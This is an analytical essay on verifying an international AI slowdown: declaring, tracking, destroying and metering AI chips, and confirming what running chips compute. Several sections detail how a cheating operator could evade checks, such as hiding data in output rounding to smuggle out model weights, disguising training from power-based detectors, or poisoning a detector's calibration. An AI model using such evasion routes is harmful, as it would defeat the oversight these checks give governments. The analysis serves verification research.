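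Developers would have less compute to spare for safer but less efficient methods, and might need neuralese sooner. Forethought considers this a serious drawback but replies that researchers will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese. Under Plan A, they would have help from very capable models with readable reasoning, rather than only from weaker models as under the alternative.

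More algorithms would also leak. Forethought would respond by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only on very large clusters, which a covert project would not have. Developers could also design chips and software for each other, so that stolen software ran poorly on other hardware.

Forethought is unsure which route is safer, but it would start with algorithms because that is easier to reverse. If aligning neuralese proves too hard, governments can permit more chips. If they start with chips and then discover that they cannot verify or destroy them reliably, they will have to scrap hardware worth enormous sums. This is a good argument about hardware, but knowledge of an efficient algorithm is even harder to get rid of than a data centre, which a government can at least demolish at great expense. Starting with algorithms is more reversible only if most of the new ones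 are useless without a very large cluster.

### Who decides which methods are too dangerous

A safety tax requires somebody to decide which methods to ban, and Plan A has no formal procedure for this. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model acquire new skills while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban because tests before release would no longer show what a model might learn to do afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

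In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic objected that the deal is incomplete because it has no procedure for settling disputes. International agreements normally limit how countries settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization's procedures do for trade. Two governments that could each destroy much of the other's economy would want to know how a disagreement would be handled before it reached that point. The critic suspected that the authors had left the procedure out because none would satisfy both the United States and China. If only those two countries could vote, they might deadlock, and neither would want to give anyone else the deciding vote.

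A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better idea. The member argued that even without one, public research and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the loose structure would deter governments, because the danger from AI seems diffuse and uncertain to them, while the danger of putting their economy at a rival's mercy would be concrete.

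The threat also raises the stakes of an ordinary dispute more than the reply suggests. Today the two governments can disagree about continual learning without either losing its data centres. MIRI's draft suggests a partial solution, since it lets developers use only methods on an approved list. If Plan A required both governments to approve a new method before anyone used it, a method they disagreed about would stay banned, and neither side would have a reason to destroy anything. The more cautious government would then decide how quickly new methods were adopted. The other might resent this, but both would know the rule before they signed.

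### One author's odds

One author personally estimates a 95 percent chance of a "great future" if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. The estimate is 50 percent for a ten-year slowdown that imposes harsh compute caps on everybody, with no exemption for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown.

These numbers are one person's opinion, based on comparing a well-run version of Plan A with a crude version of the alternative. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety work, and the AI Futures Project's rules for American developers include a minimum share for it. The author gives no estimate for a compute cut that governments carry out equally well.

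The 95 percent also seems to apply only if the deal lasts, and a co-author thinks it has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Suppose both kinds of slowdown have a 50 percent chance of failing, and that failure leaves the same 20 percent chance of a great future as no slowdown. The overall chance of a great future is then 57.5 percent under Plan A and 35 percent under the crude cap. If dry tinder meant that a failed Plan A always ended in disaster, Plan A's figure would fall to 47.5 percent, still higher than the cap's. But if a well-run cut in compute gave an 80 percent chance of a great future when it lasted, instead of the crude cap's 50, its overall figure would be 50 percent. It would then beat Plan A if a failed Plan A left less than a 5 percent chance of a great future.

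## Whether a cut in chips can be verified

A government that gives up chips will want to know how many its rival started with and how many are left. Inspectors could establish most of this with records, site visits and cameras, and new technology would mainly reduce the number of visits. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements on AI, though others would need major investment. Undeclared chips are a harder problem because there is no proven way to find a small secret data centre, and a hidden stock too small to matter much today could become very important after a deep cut.

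### The baseline declaration

A declaration needs no new technology, but the parties must agree on which chips to include. Plan A would mainly cover AI chips for data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. No government could enlist that many in secret. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. A declaration can therefore leave out consumer devices for now. Under Plan A, this exemption would be reconsidered if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

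The parties also have to decide which country's total a chip belongs to. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including a good deal of capacity that Chinese users use remotely through cloud services. If each country declares the chips on its own territory, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad will count toward another country's total, or toward none if that country has not signed. China could then destroy half its declared chips and rent replacements abroad. Declaring chips by user would prevent this, but the figures would be much harder to check because cloud customers change.

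The United States could compile most of its declaration from a few companies' inventories. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Outsiders know much less about China's stock. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, or from 36 percent below its central estimate to 71 percent above it. Greenblatt's proposal to destroy chips assumes that intelligence agencies could estimate the stock to within 5 percent. They have better sources than a newsletter does, but no public evidence shows how accurate their estimates are. A government could not rely on its rival's own count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise says that AI companies' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks.

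### Comparing the declaration with production and sales records

Auditors can test a declaration against the records of the companies that made, shipped and bought the chips. The calculation is simple:

expected stock = chips made or imported − chips exported, destroyed or scrapped

Suppose 3 million chips entered a country, 200,000 left it and 100,000 went for scrap (invented figures). The country should have 2.7 million. If it declares 2.6 million, it has to explain the missing 100,000 before any country makes a cut.

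Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg comparison of this kind for Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison does not show where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

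Trade statistics are less precise. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Many servers contain no AI chips, so auditors could not convert the difference into a number of missing chips. Detailed records can identify individual shipments, but searching them is slow. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and corporate data. It found 56 restricted NVIDIA chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At roughly $31,000 for an H100, the combined sum would buy fewer than 500 chips.

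Even the best public totals contain large errors. Epoch AI builds its ownership figures from chip companies' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. In April 2026, it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's NVIDIA chips from its estimate for other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Governments could avoid much of this error by requiring NVIDIA and its competitors to hand over their sales records.

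In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory use Epoch databases, which they date to 2025, to show how many AI chips can be traced through public records. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. (The total matches Epoch's figure for H100-equivalents, so the counts are probably in that unit.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

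### Counting chips on site

Inspectors could begin counting chips almost immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods may let many small ones work as one.

Inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead of opening every server. If 1 percent of the racks at a site did not contain the chips in the register, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). Inspectors would also need to confirm that each type of chip was no faster than its owner claimed. The essay on chip regulation says that the US government introduced a similar check in January 2026 as part of its policy on selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers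 have to send their chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that the chips do not exceed their reported performance.

New technology could reduce the number of inspection visits. A chip could answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must be within 1,500 kilometres. The chip's owner might prefer this to an inspection because it would reveal only the chip's general location. But the chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, which MIRI warns a well-resourced attacker could extract from today's chips and use to fake their location. This check would therefore have to wait for tamper-resistant chips.

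### Destroying chips or switching them off

To verify destruction, inspectors would match each chip to the register, watch a machine shred it and delete the entry. Before the shredding, they should test a sample to check that the chips work. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips, 50,000 of which no longer work, and agrees to destroy 200,000. If it hands over all the broken ones, it loses only 150,000 working chips. That cuts its working stock by about 16 percent, although the register shrinks by 20 percent.

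Inspectors can also verify that chips are switched off using only existing equipment, such as cameras and electricity meters, but they have to keep watching. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt MIRI's rule of switching off chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even if every other check fails, because the operator of a large site can cut the power to all its chips from a single point.

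Inspectors could more easily confirm that a whole site was off than that a tenth of its chips were. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and closing it should eliminate nearly all of that. If a site ten times as large switched off 10,000 chips, its power draw would fall by only about a tenth, which inspectors might struggle to distinguish from a temporary drop in use. Governments that wanted simple checks would therefore close whole sites and leave the others running.

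### Tracking new chips

A cut achieves little if new chips can reach undeclared sites. Fortunately, few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

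Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. Governments would normally keep chips from leaving this system, and would stop production at any factory whose chips inspectors could not track. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production everywhere, which is feasible because only a handful of plants would have to close.

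Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. The essay defending the plan compares these controls with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, and includes a guess that they might raise chip prices by a few percent. According to the essay, the January 2026 rules already require chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and to confirm that those customers do the same with their own customers.

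Export controls show how tracking can fail after a sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up alleged smuggling cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for claims that might be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount a typical seller might handle, which gave about 700,000. The two results broadly agree, but the share of smuggling that comes to light is a guess based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch's range for it runs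 from 10 to 80 percent.

A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so the police there don't help American officials, but a government that had signed a treaty would have a duty to stop the trade. That duty would help less if the government itself wanted to cheat, because inspectors would then have to catch the chips before they disappeared from the factory's records.

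### Why hidden sites are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, including MIRI's draft and the work of Scher and Thiergart and of Harack and colleagues. They divide the task into three sub-problems:

- preventing escape from the control regime, which means stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go to monitored sites;
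- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody declared.

The eight proposals pay most attention to monitored chips. Together they contain 15 kinds of measure for preventing escape, 11 for controlling new chips and 8 for finding hidden chips. Two of the proposals contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

Four of the proposals ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lower the limit, the smaller the sites inspectors have to find. At 40 percent of their rated speed, about 79,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, and a site of that size would draw about 79 MW. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only 79 H100s. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the limit, and inspectors would have to look for even smaller sites.

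Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit fell, inspectors would first lose the ability to detect hidden sites. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip whatever the limit is, and can track each new one from the factory. But to find a hidden site, they need something that distinguishes it from an ordinary building, and small sites have few distinguishing features.

| Size of site | Power draw | Visible cooling equipment | Similar equipment elsewhere |
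|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a test in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold depends on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

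Electricity records are of limited help in verifying a cut in chips. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals also use power around the clock. Inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records, but they could use satellite images without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends these images as one independent check among several, since permits and company publications alone are not enough.

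These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Whistleblowers might reveal a site that satellites miss, but a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

More research on detection may not help much, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that progress may be easier on the other two sub-problems. Mutually trusted chips would not solve detection either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a design for checking how known data centres use their chips, leaves unknown data centres out of its scope and suggests that the solutions there are more political than technical. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules at home, and do not examine the political question of how the United States and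 China would check each other's enforcement.

### What the estimates of hidden compute measure

*Introducing Plan A* is much more optimistic. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly by finding the largest data centres and following customer records for the rest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute.

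By contrast, Epoch had located the data centres for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. The figures are compatible because they measure different things.

| Share of world AI compute | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Chips in large data centres that researchers had located from public information | Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data |
| 78% | Chips that researchers had traced to an owner, wherever they were | Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data |
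| 98.5% | Chips that two cooperating governments might be able to track | *Introducing Plan A* |
| About 99% | Chips in data centres large enough to declare | Rodriguez and Cox |
| About 3% | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 0.5% | Chips that a covert Chinese project might divert | AI Futures Project |

Researchers reached the first two figures without any power to demand records or enter buildings. The 15 percent comes from a project that looked only for large sites, so it is a poor guide to how many a government could find. The 98.5 percent is a forecast for governments that have those powers and want to use them. To reach it, they would have to trace about 4.2 million of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch could not name. That seems possible with full sales records, but nobody has tried it. As for the 99 percent, a government could declare a large data centre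 and still hide a small one.

The smuggling estimate measures how many chips escaped American controls. The Chinese government may know where they are and could declare them if it signed an agreement. If it wanted to cheat, these chips would be an obvious choice to hide, because their sales records no longer identify their owners. A stock of 0.5 percent, or 101,000 chips, is less than a sixth of Epoch's central estimate and less than 4 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of everything China has. It is a reasonable median, but a government deciding how deeply to cut should also prepare for a larger figure. *Introducing Plan A* does this with a scenario in which China has hidden the entire untracked 1.5 percent.

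The AI Futures Project's plan can tolerate a hidden stock of chips because it lets the legal stock grow. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in early 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that even with 1.5 percent hidden, a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Under a plan that shrinks the legal stock, the same number of hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

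### How a deep cut magnifies a small hidden stock

Suppose 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips stay hidden. The parties declare the other 20,099,000 and reduce them to a tenth, or 2,009,900. The 101,000 hidden chips are now part of a world total of 2,110,900, so their share has risen from 0.5 percent to 4.8 percent. In general:

hidden share after the cut = h ÷ (h + k × (1 − h))

Here h is the share hidden at the start and k is the fraction of the declared stock that the parties keep. The table applies the formula to four values of h. The lowest is the optimistic end of the AI Futures Project's 80 percent range for unmonitored compute, and the highest roughly corresponds to the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for.

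| Hidden at the start | Declared stock cut to a half | Cut to a tenth | Cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 3.0% | 13% | 60% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% | 84% |

A world average understates the advantage if one country owns all the hidden chips. Suppose the United States has 75 percent of the declared stock and China 15 percent, and China hides the 101,000 chips. After a cut to a tenth, China has about 301,000 declared chips, and the hidden ones add a third to that. The actual American lead is then 3.7 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 in declared chips. After a cut to a hundredth, the actual ratio is about 1.1 to 1, and if the parties cut to below 0.8 percent, China moves ahead.

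The cheater could also devote every hidden chip to capability research, while most legal chips served customers. If the parties kept a tenth of the declared stock and applied the AI Futures Project's 5 percent limit on capability research, the covert project would have about 100,000 chips for that research, as many as all the legal developers in the world combined.

In less than five months, a covert project with 101,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could match the compute used to train Grok 4. It could do the same without any cut in chips, but today several companies have far more compute and would stay ahead of it.

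### How deep to cut, and in what order

The parties could agree in advance on the largest share of the remaining chips that could be hidden, and stop cutting when the hidden share might reach that limit. If the limit were 5 percent and they believed that 0.5 percent of chips were hidden at the start, they could reduce the declared stock to 9.5 percent of its original size. If 1.5 percent might be hidden, they would have to stop at 29 percent. If 5 percent might be hidden, they could not safely cut until they had found more of the missing chips.

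A first cut of 20 or even 50 percent is therefore much less risky than a cut of 90 percent. The parties don't need to find every chip before they begin, but they need to control new chips first. If factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 0.5 percent of them escaped tracking (invented figures), the hidden stock in the example would grow by 50,000 a year, about half its original size, while the legal stock shrank. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking works, inspectors only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

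Inspectors should keep searching between cuts, because each additional site they find permits a deeper cut. Verification might also improve with time. A member of the Plan A team expects technologies such as lie detectors to make the team very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The parties should not schedule a 99 percent cut based on this forecast, but they could wait to see whether it comes true.

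For the deeper stages, there is also a case for switching chips off before destroying them. If inspectors then found a secret site with 100,000 chips, the other side could turn its own chips back on within days. If it had already destroyed them, it would have to wait for factories to make more. But the stored chips form an overhang, and either side could use finding a much smaller site as an excuse to restart everything. The parties could limit both dangers by storing only enough chips to match the largest hidden stock they thought plausible, and destroying the rest.

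## Whether the use of chips and methods can be verified

All four designs leave some chips running, and most limit what those chips may do. After counting the chips at a data centre, an inspector still has to find out whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into confirming that the declared jobs ran as the operator described them and confirming that those jobs account for nearly everything the chips did. An operator could cheat by lying about a job or by leaving it out of the declaration, and the same check rarely catches both.

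| Check | What a pass shows | What a rival learns | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The sampled jobs ran as declared | Whether the results match, if the design works | Engineers are building a pilot on one rack |
| Accounting for all operations | Declared jobs leave little capacity for others | How busy the chips are, and possibly more | Experiments on single chips |
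| Checking memory | The memory holds nothing undeclared at that moment | Almost nothing | Early research |
| Limiting communication | Chips cannot exchange data fast enough for ordinary training | How much data moves | Feasible within about a year |
| Guarantees built into chips | Whatever the hardware can report | The agreed report, unless the chip has a back door | Needs years of development |

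### Re-running sampled jobs

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could check jobs without reading a company's secrets. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the servers. The operator keeps these records and gives the inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. If anyone altered a record, it would no longer match its hash. Later, the inspectors choose some records at random, and the operator has to load the full records into a secure computer, which re-runs the jobs and reports the result in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand. The operator can't prepare a false record for the chosen jobs, because it handed over the hashes before it knew which jobs the inspectors would choose.

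Checking a small sample of jobs can be enough, as it was for counting racks. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are prohibited and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 95 percent with 300 checks. The total number of jobs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300.

The calculation assumes that the record includes every job, that the operator cannot influence the choice, and that re-running a prohibited job always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of prohibited jobs, inspectors would need about 600 checks. The calculation also assumes that 1 percent of jobs are prohibited, but a cheater can easily lower that share. One huge training run among a million small jobs would have a 0.03 percent chance of turning up in a sample of 300. Inspectors should therefore sample chip-hours instead of jobs. In the earlier example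 of a fleet of 800,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP took 0.6 percent of a month's chip-hours, so about 500 samples would give a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Checks must also pass honest jobs, which is difficult because chips round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in rounding can change a model's answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model with the same input can give different outputs on different GPUs, so inspectors cannot treat every mismatch as cheating. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a way to check outputs despite these differences, cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs.

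Inspectors could tolerate small mismatches, but a cheater could then hide information in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that even with careful re-running, about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) could still carry hidden messages. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every output.

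A better solution is to remove the uncertainty. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software gives exactly repeatable results if the operator records the right details of each run and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya could reproduce the results of several kinds of NVIDIA GPU with software alone, so inspectors would not need identical hardware. The rounding errors then become evidence of which software and chips the operator actually used.

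Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the state of practical work in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo has an interest in making the field look promising, and its one-rack pilot is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

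### Accounting for everything the chips did

Re-running a job cannot show what else the chip was doing. To find out, inspectors need an independent measure of the chip's total work. A power meter looks like a good one because every operation uses energy and the meter can sit on the supply cable, outside the operator's control.

An operator can change how much energy each operation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. An operation took 19.5 picojoules with 32-bit numbers chosen to use a lot of energy, and 0.786 with 8-bit zeros, a 25-fold difference. A chip doing a small number of high-energy operations could therefore draw the same power as one doing many more low-energy operations.

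From such measurements they calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out. It is the smaller of two limits, each expressed as a fraction of what the chip could do if it ran only the declared type of operation:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden one might take. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and g is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work 8-bit ones, the measurements give energies of 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, a b of about 0.26 and a g of 2. The worst case for the inspector comes when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity:

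energy limit = 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The meter alone therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. A real cheater might not reach this limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 percent.

If inspectors can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the agreement restricts the operator in other ways, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. That is about the error Dean and Larsen hoped for. An error of that size would be tolerable under a 20 percent cap on capability research but not under a 5 percent cap. The figures come from laboratory tests of individual GPUs, and nobody knows how well they apply to a large site.

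### Recognising the type of work

Electricity may be a better guide to the kind of work a chip is doing than to the amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work (inference and idling) and raised an alarm whenever the current differed from them. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about 3 seconds.

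Earlier detectors learned from examples of training and did badly when an operator disguised training in a new way. According to Kimpson, one of them recognised ordinary training with 98 percent accuracy but caught only 43 percent of one disguised form. Kimpson did not test the new method against that disguise, or against an operator who knew how the detector worked and adapted to it.

The method also depends on a recording that includes all permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the alarm goes off almost constantly and they notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training and later miss it, with nothing to alert the inspectors. In one test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs. Inspectors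 would have to watch the recording session and later test the detector with their own training runs.

False alarms would be another problem on a large site. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is a good rate for a single GPU, but the same rate on 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occurred on many chips together. An alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, since the program reacts the same way to training and to harmless scientific computing.

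A meter that reports only total power reveals little to a rival, but finer measurements can reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. A detailed sensor would therefore probably have to send its data to a sealed device that reported only alarms.

### Letting chips do inference and nothing else

MIRI's draft suggests using slow cables so that chips can do inference but not large-scale training. The overview *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers this and other limits on communication between chips. Governments could replace the cables between server racks, which carry around 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that run at ordinary internet speeds. They could also install devices that limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second.

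Customers would hardly notice the second limit. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month with roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, so a rack with 100 of them would handle about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second. But ordinary training might require racks to exchange 10-gigabyte updates thousands of times. At 100 kilobytes a second, each exchange would take more than a day.

The overview's author thinks governments could install both measures securely with a year of preparation, but doubts that they would slow training much. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers train it on the successful attempts. Most of the computing is inference, which can continue on slow connections while a smaller group of chips does the training. The author would therefore want at least one further check:

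- proof that the declared inference accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory;
- a complete wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes;
- re-running accurate enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of outgoing data open to misuse, compared with 1 percent in current prototypes.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains how inspectors could verify the second. They send the operator enough random numbers to fill the memory, then ask for the numbers back. The operator can return them only if it has stored all of them, which leaves no room for anything else. Afterwards the operator reloads the approved model. The inspectors learn almost nothing, because the numbers are meaningless.

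A small model is hard to rule out because it takes up very little of a large machine's memory. A rack with 100 modern GPUs might have 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a 1-gigabyte model would fill 0.005 percent of it. The wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 percent of the memory to exclude such a model, and samdorey accepts that a small amount may be impossible to wipe. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates frequent wipes as possibly impractical. It originally reported no known prototype that met any of the three standards, but a later addition says that re-running outputs and proving what the memory holds would probably work.

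Even a successful check might work for only a year or so. Training needs fast connections because of the algorithms developers currently use, and they would have a strong reason to invent algorithms that don't need them. If AI systems were already doing most AI research, the author would not rely on these checks at all. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give inspectors some additional limits to check, such as caps on chip speed or on the precision of the chips' numbers.

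### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers could also build checks into the hardware, as CNAS proposed with its security module. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and produce checkable statements about the chip's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists further uses for such a device, including reporting which data a training run used and proving that the chip had not performed certain operations. Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

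The device would reveal only what the parties had agreed to disclose, unless it had a back door, and a rival would suspect that it did. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and China would presumably think of this example too.

The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification. Every chip would carry both processors and lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. The part that compared the outputs would still need protection that both sides trusted, perhaps one country's enclosure inside the other's. This arrangement would raise the cost of the security from perhaps 5 percent of the chip's price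 to 10 percent.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies the approach as needing more research. It cites an estimate that strong physical security would take several years, which is broadly in line with estimates from CNAS and MIRI.

### Confidential checks or open access

These checks are meant to let a rival learn whether the operator obeyed the rules and very little else. Baker and colleagues would combine them in layers, so that a cheater who defeated one would still face the others. Three layers are technical (security features on the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies). A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. But for now, Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the technical layers, while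 the human ones could offer some assurance with little preparation.

Harack and colleagues similarly expect that rules on what data centres compute could be verified within a few years of serious effort. None of the agreements they consider verifiable today includes such rules. One scheme would combine special monitoring hardware in data centres with a shared facility, trusted by both sides, for examining the confidential records. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites and that the rules cover even intelligence agencies' computers.

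AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments do not need to wait for better technology to verify a slowdown. Its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would send American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Many companies already record their employees' screens and log every experiment, so giving inspectors access might take little more than new accounts. AI agents could search the records for anything suspicious.

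The proposal has an advantage in enforcing rules about research. A technical check can show that the declared code ran, but someone still has to decide whether that code is safety research or an attempt to build a stronger model. An inspector who can read the plans and question the team can judge this much better. The article suggests inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and examine which skills a company's training data would improve.

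The claim that no new technology is necessary seems right for a company that broadly intends to obey, but less convincing for a government that intends to cheat. AI Frontiers compares its inspectors with those who counted American and Russian warheads by hand. Inspectors can see a warhead, however, whereas much of the evidence in an AI company consists of records produced by the company's own computers. Dean and Larsen considered ordinary company logs too unreliable for this reason. False records would have to fool people who work in the building every day, which would be difficult but perhaps possible for a state. To find undeclared projects, the AI Frontiers article relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data.

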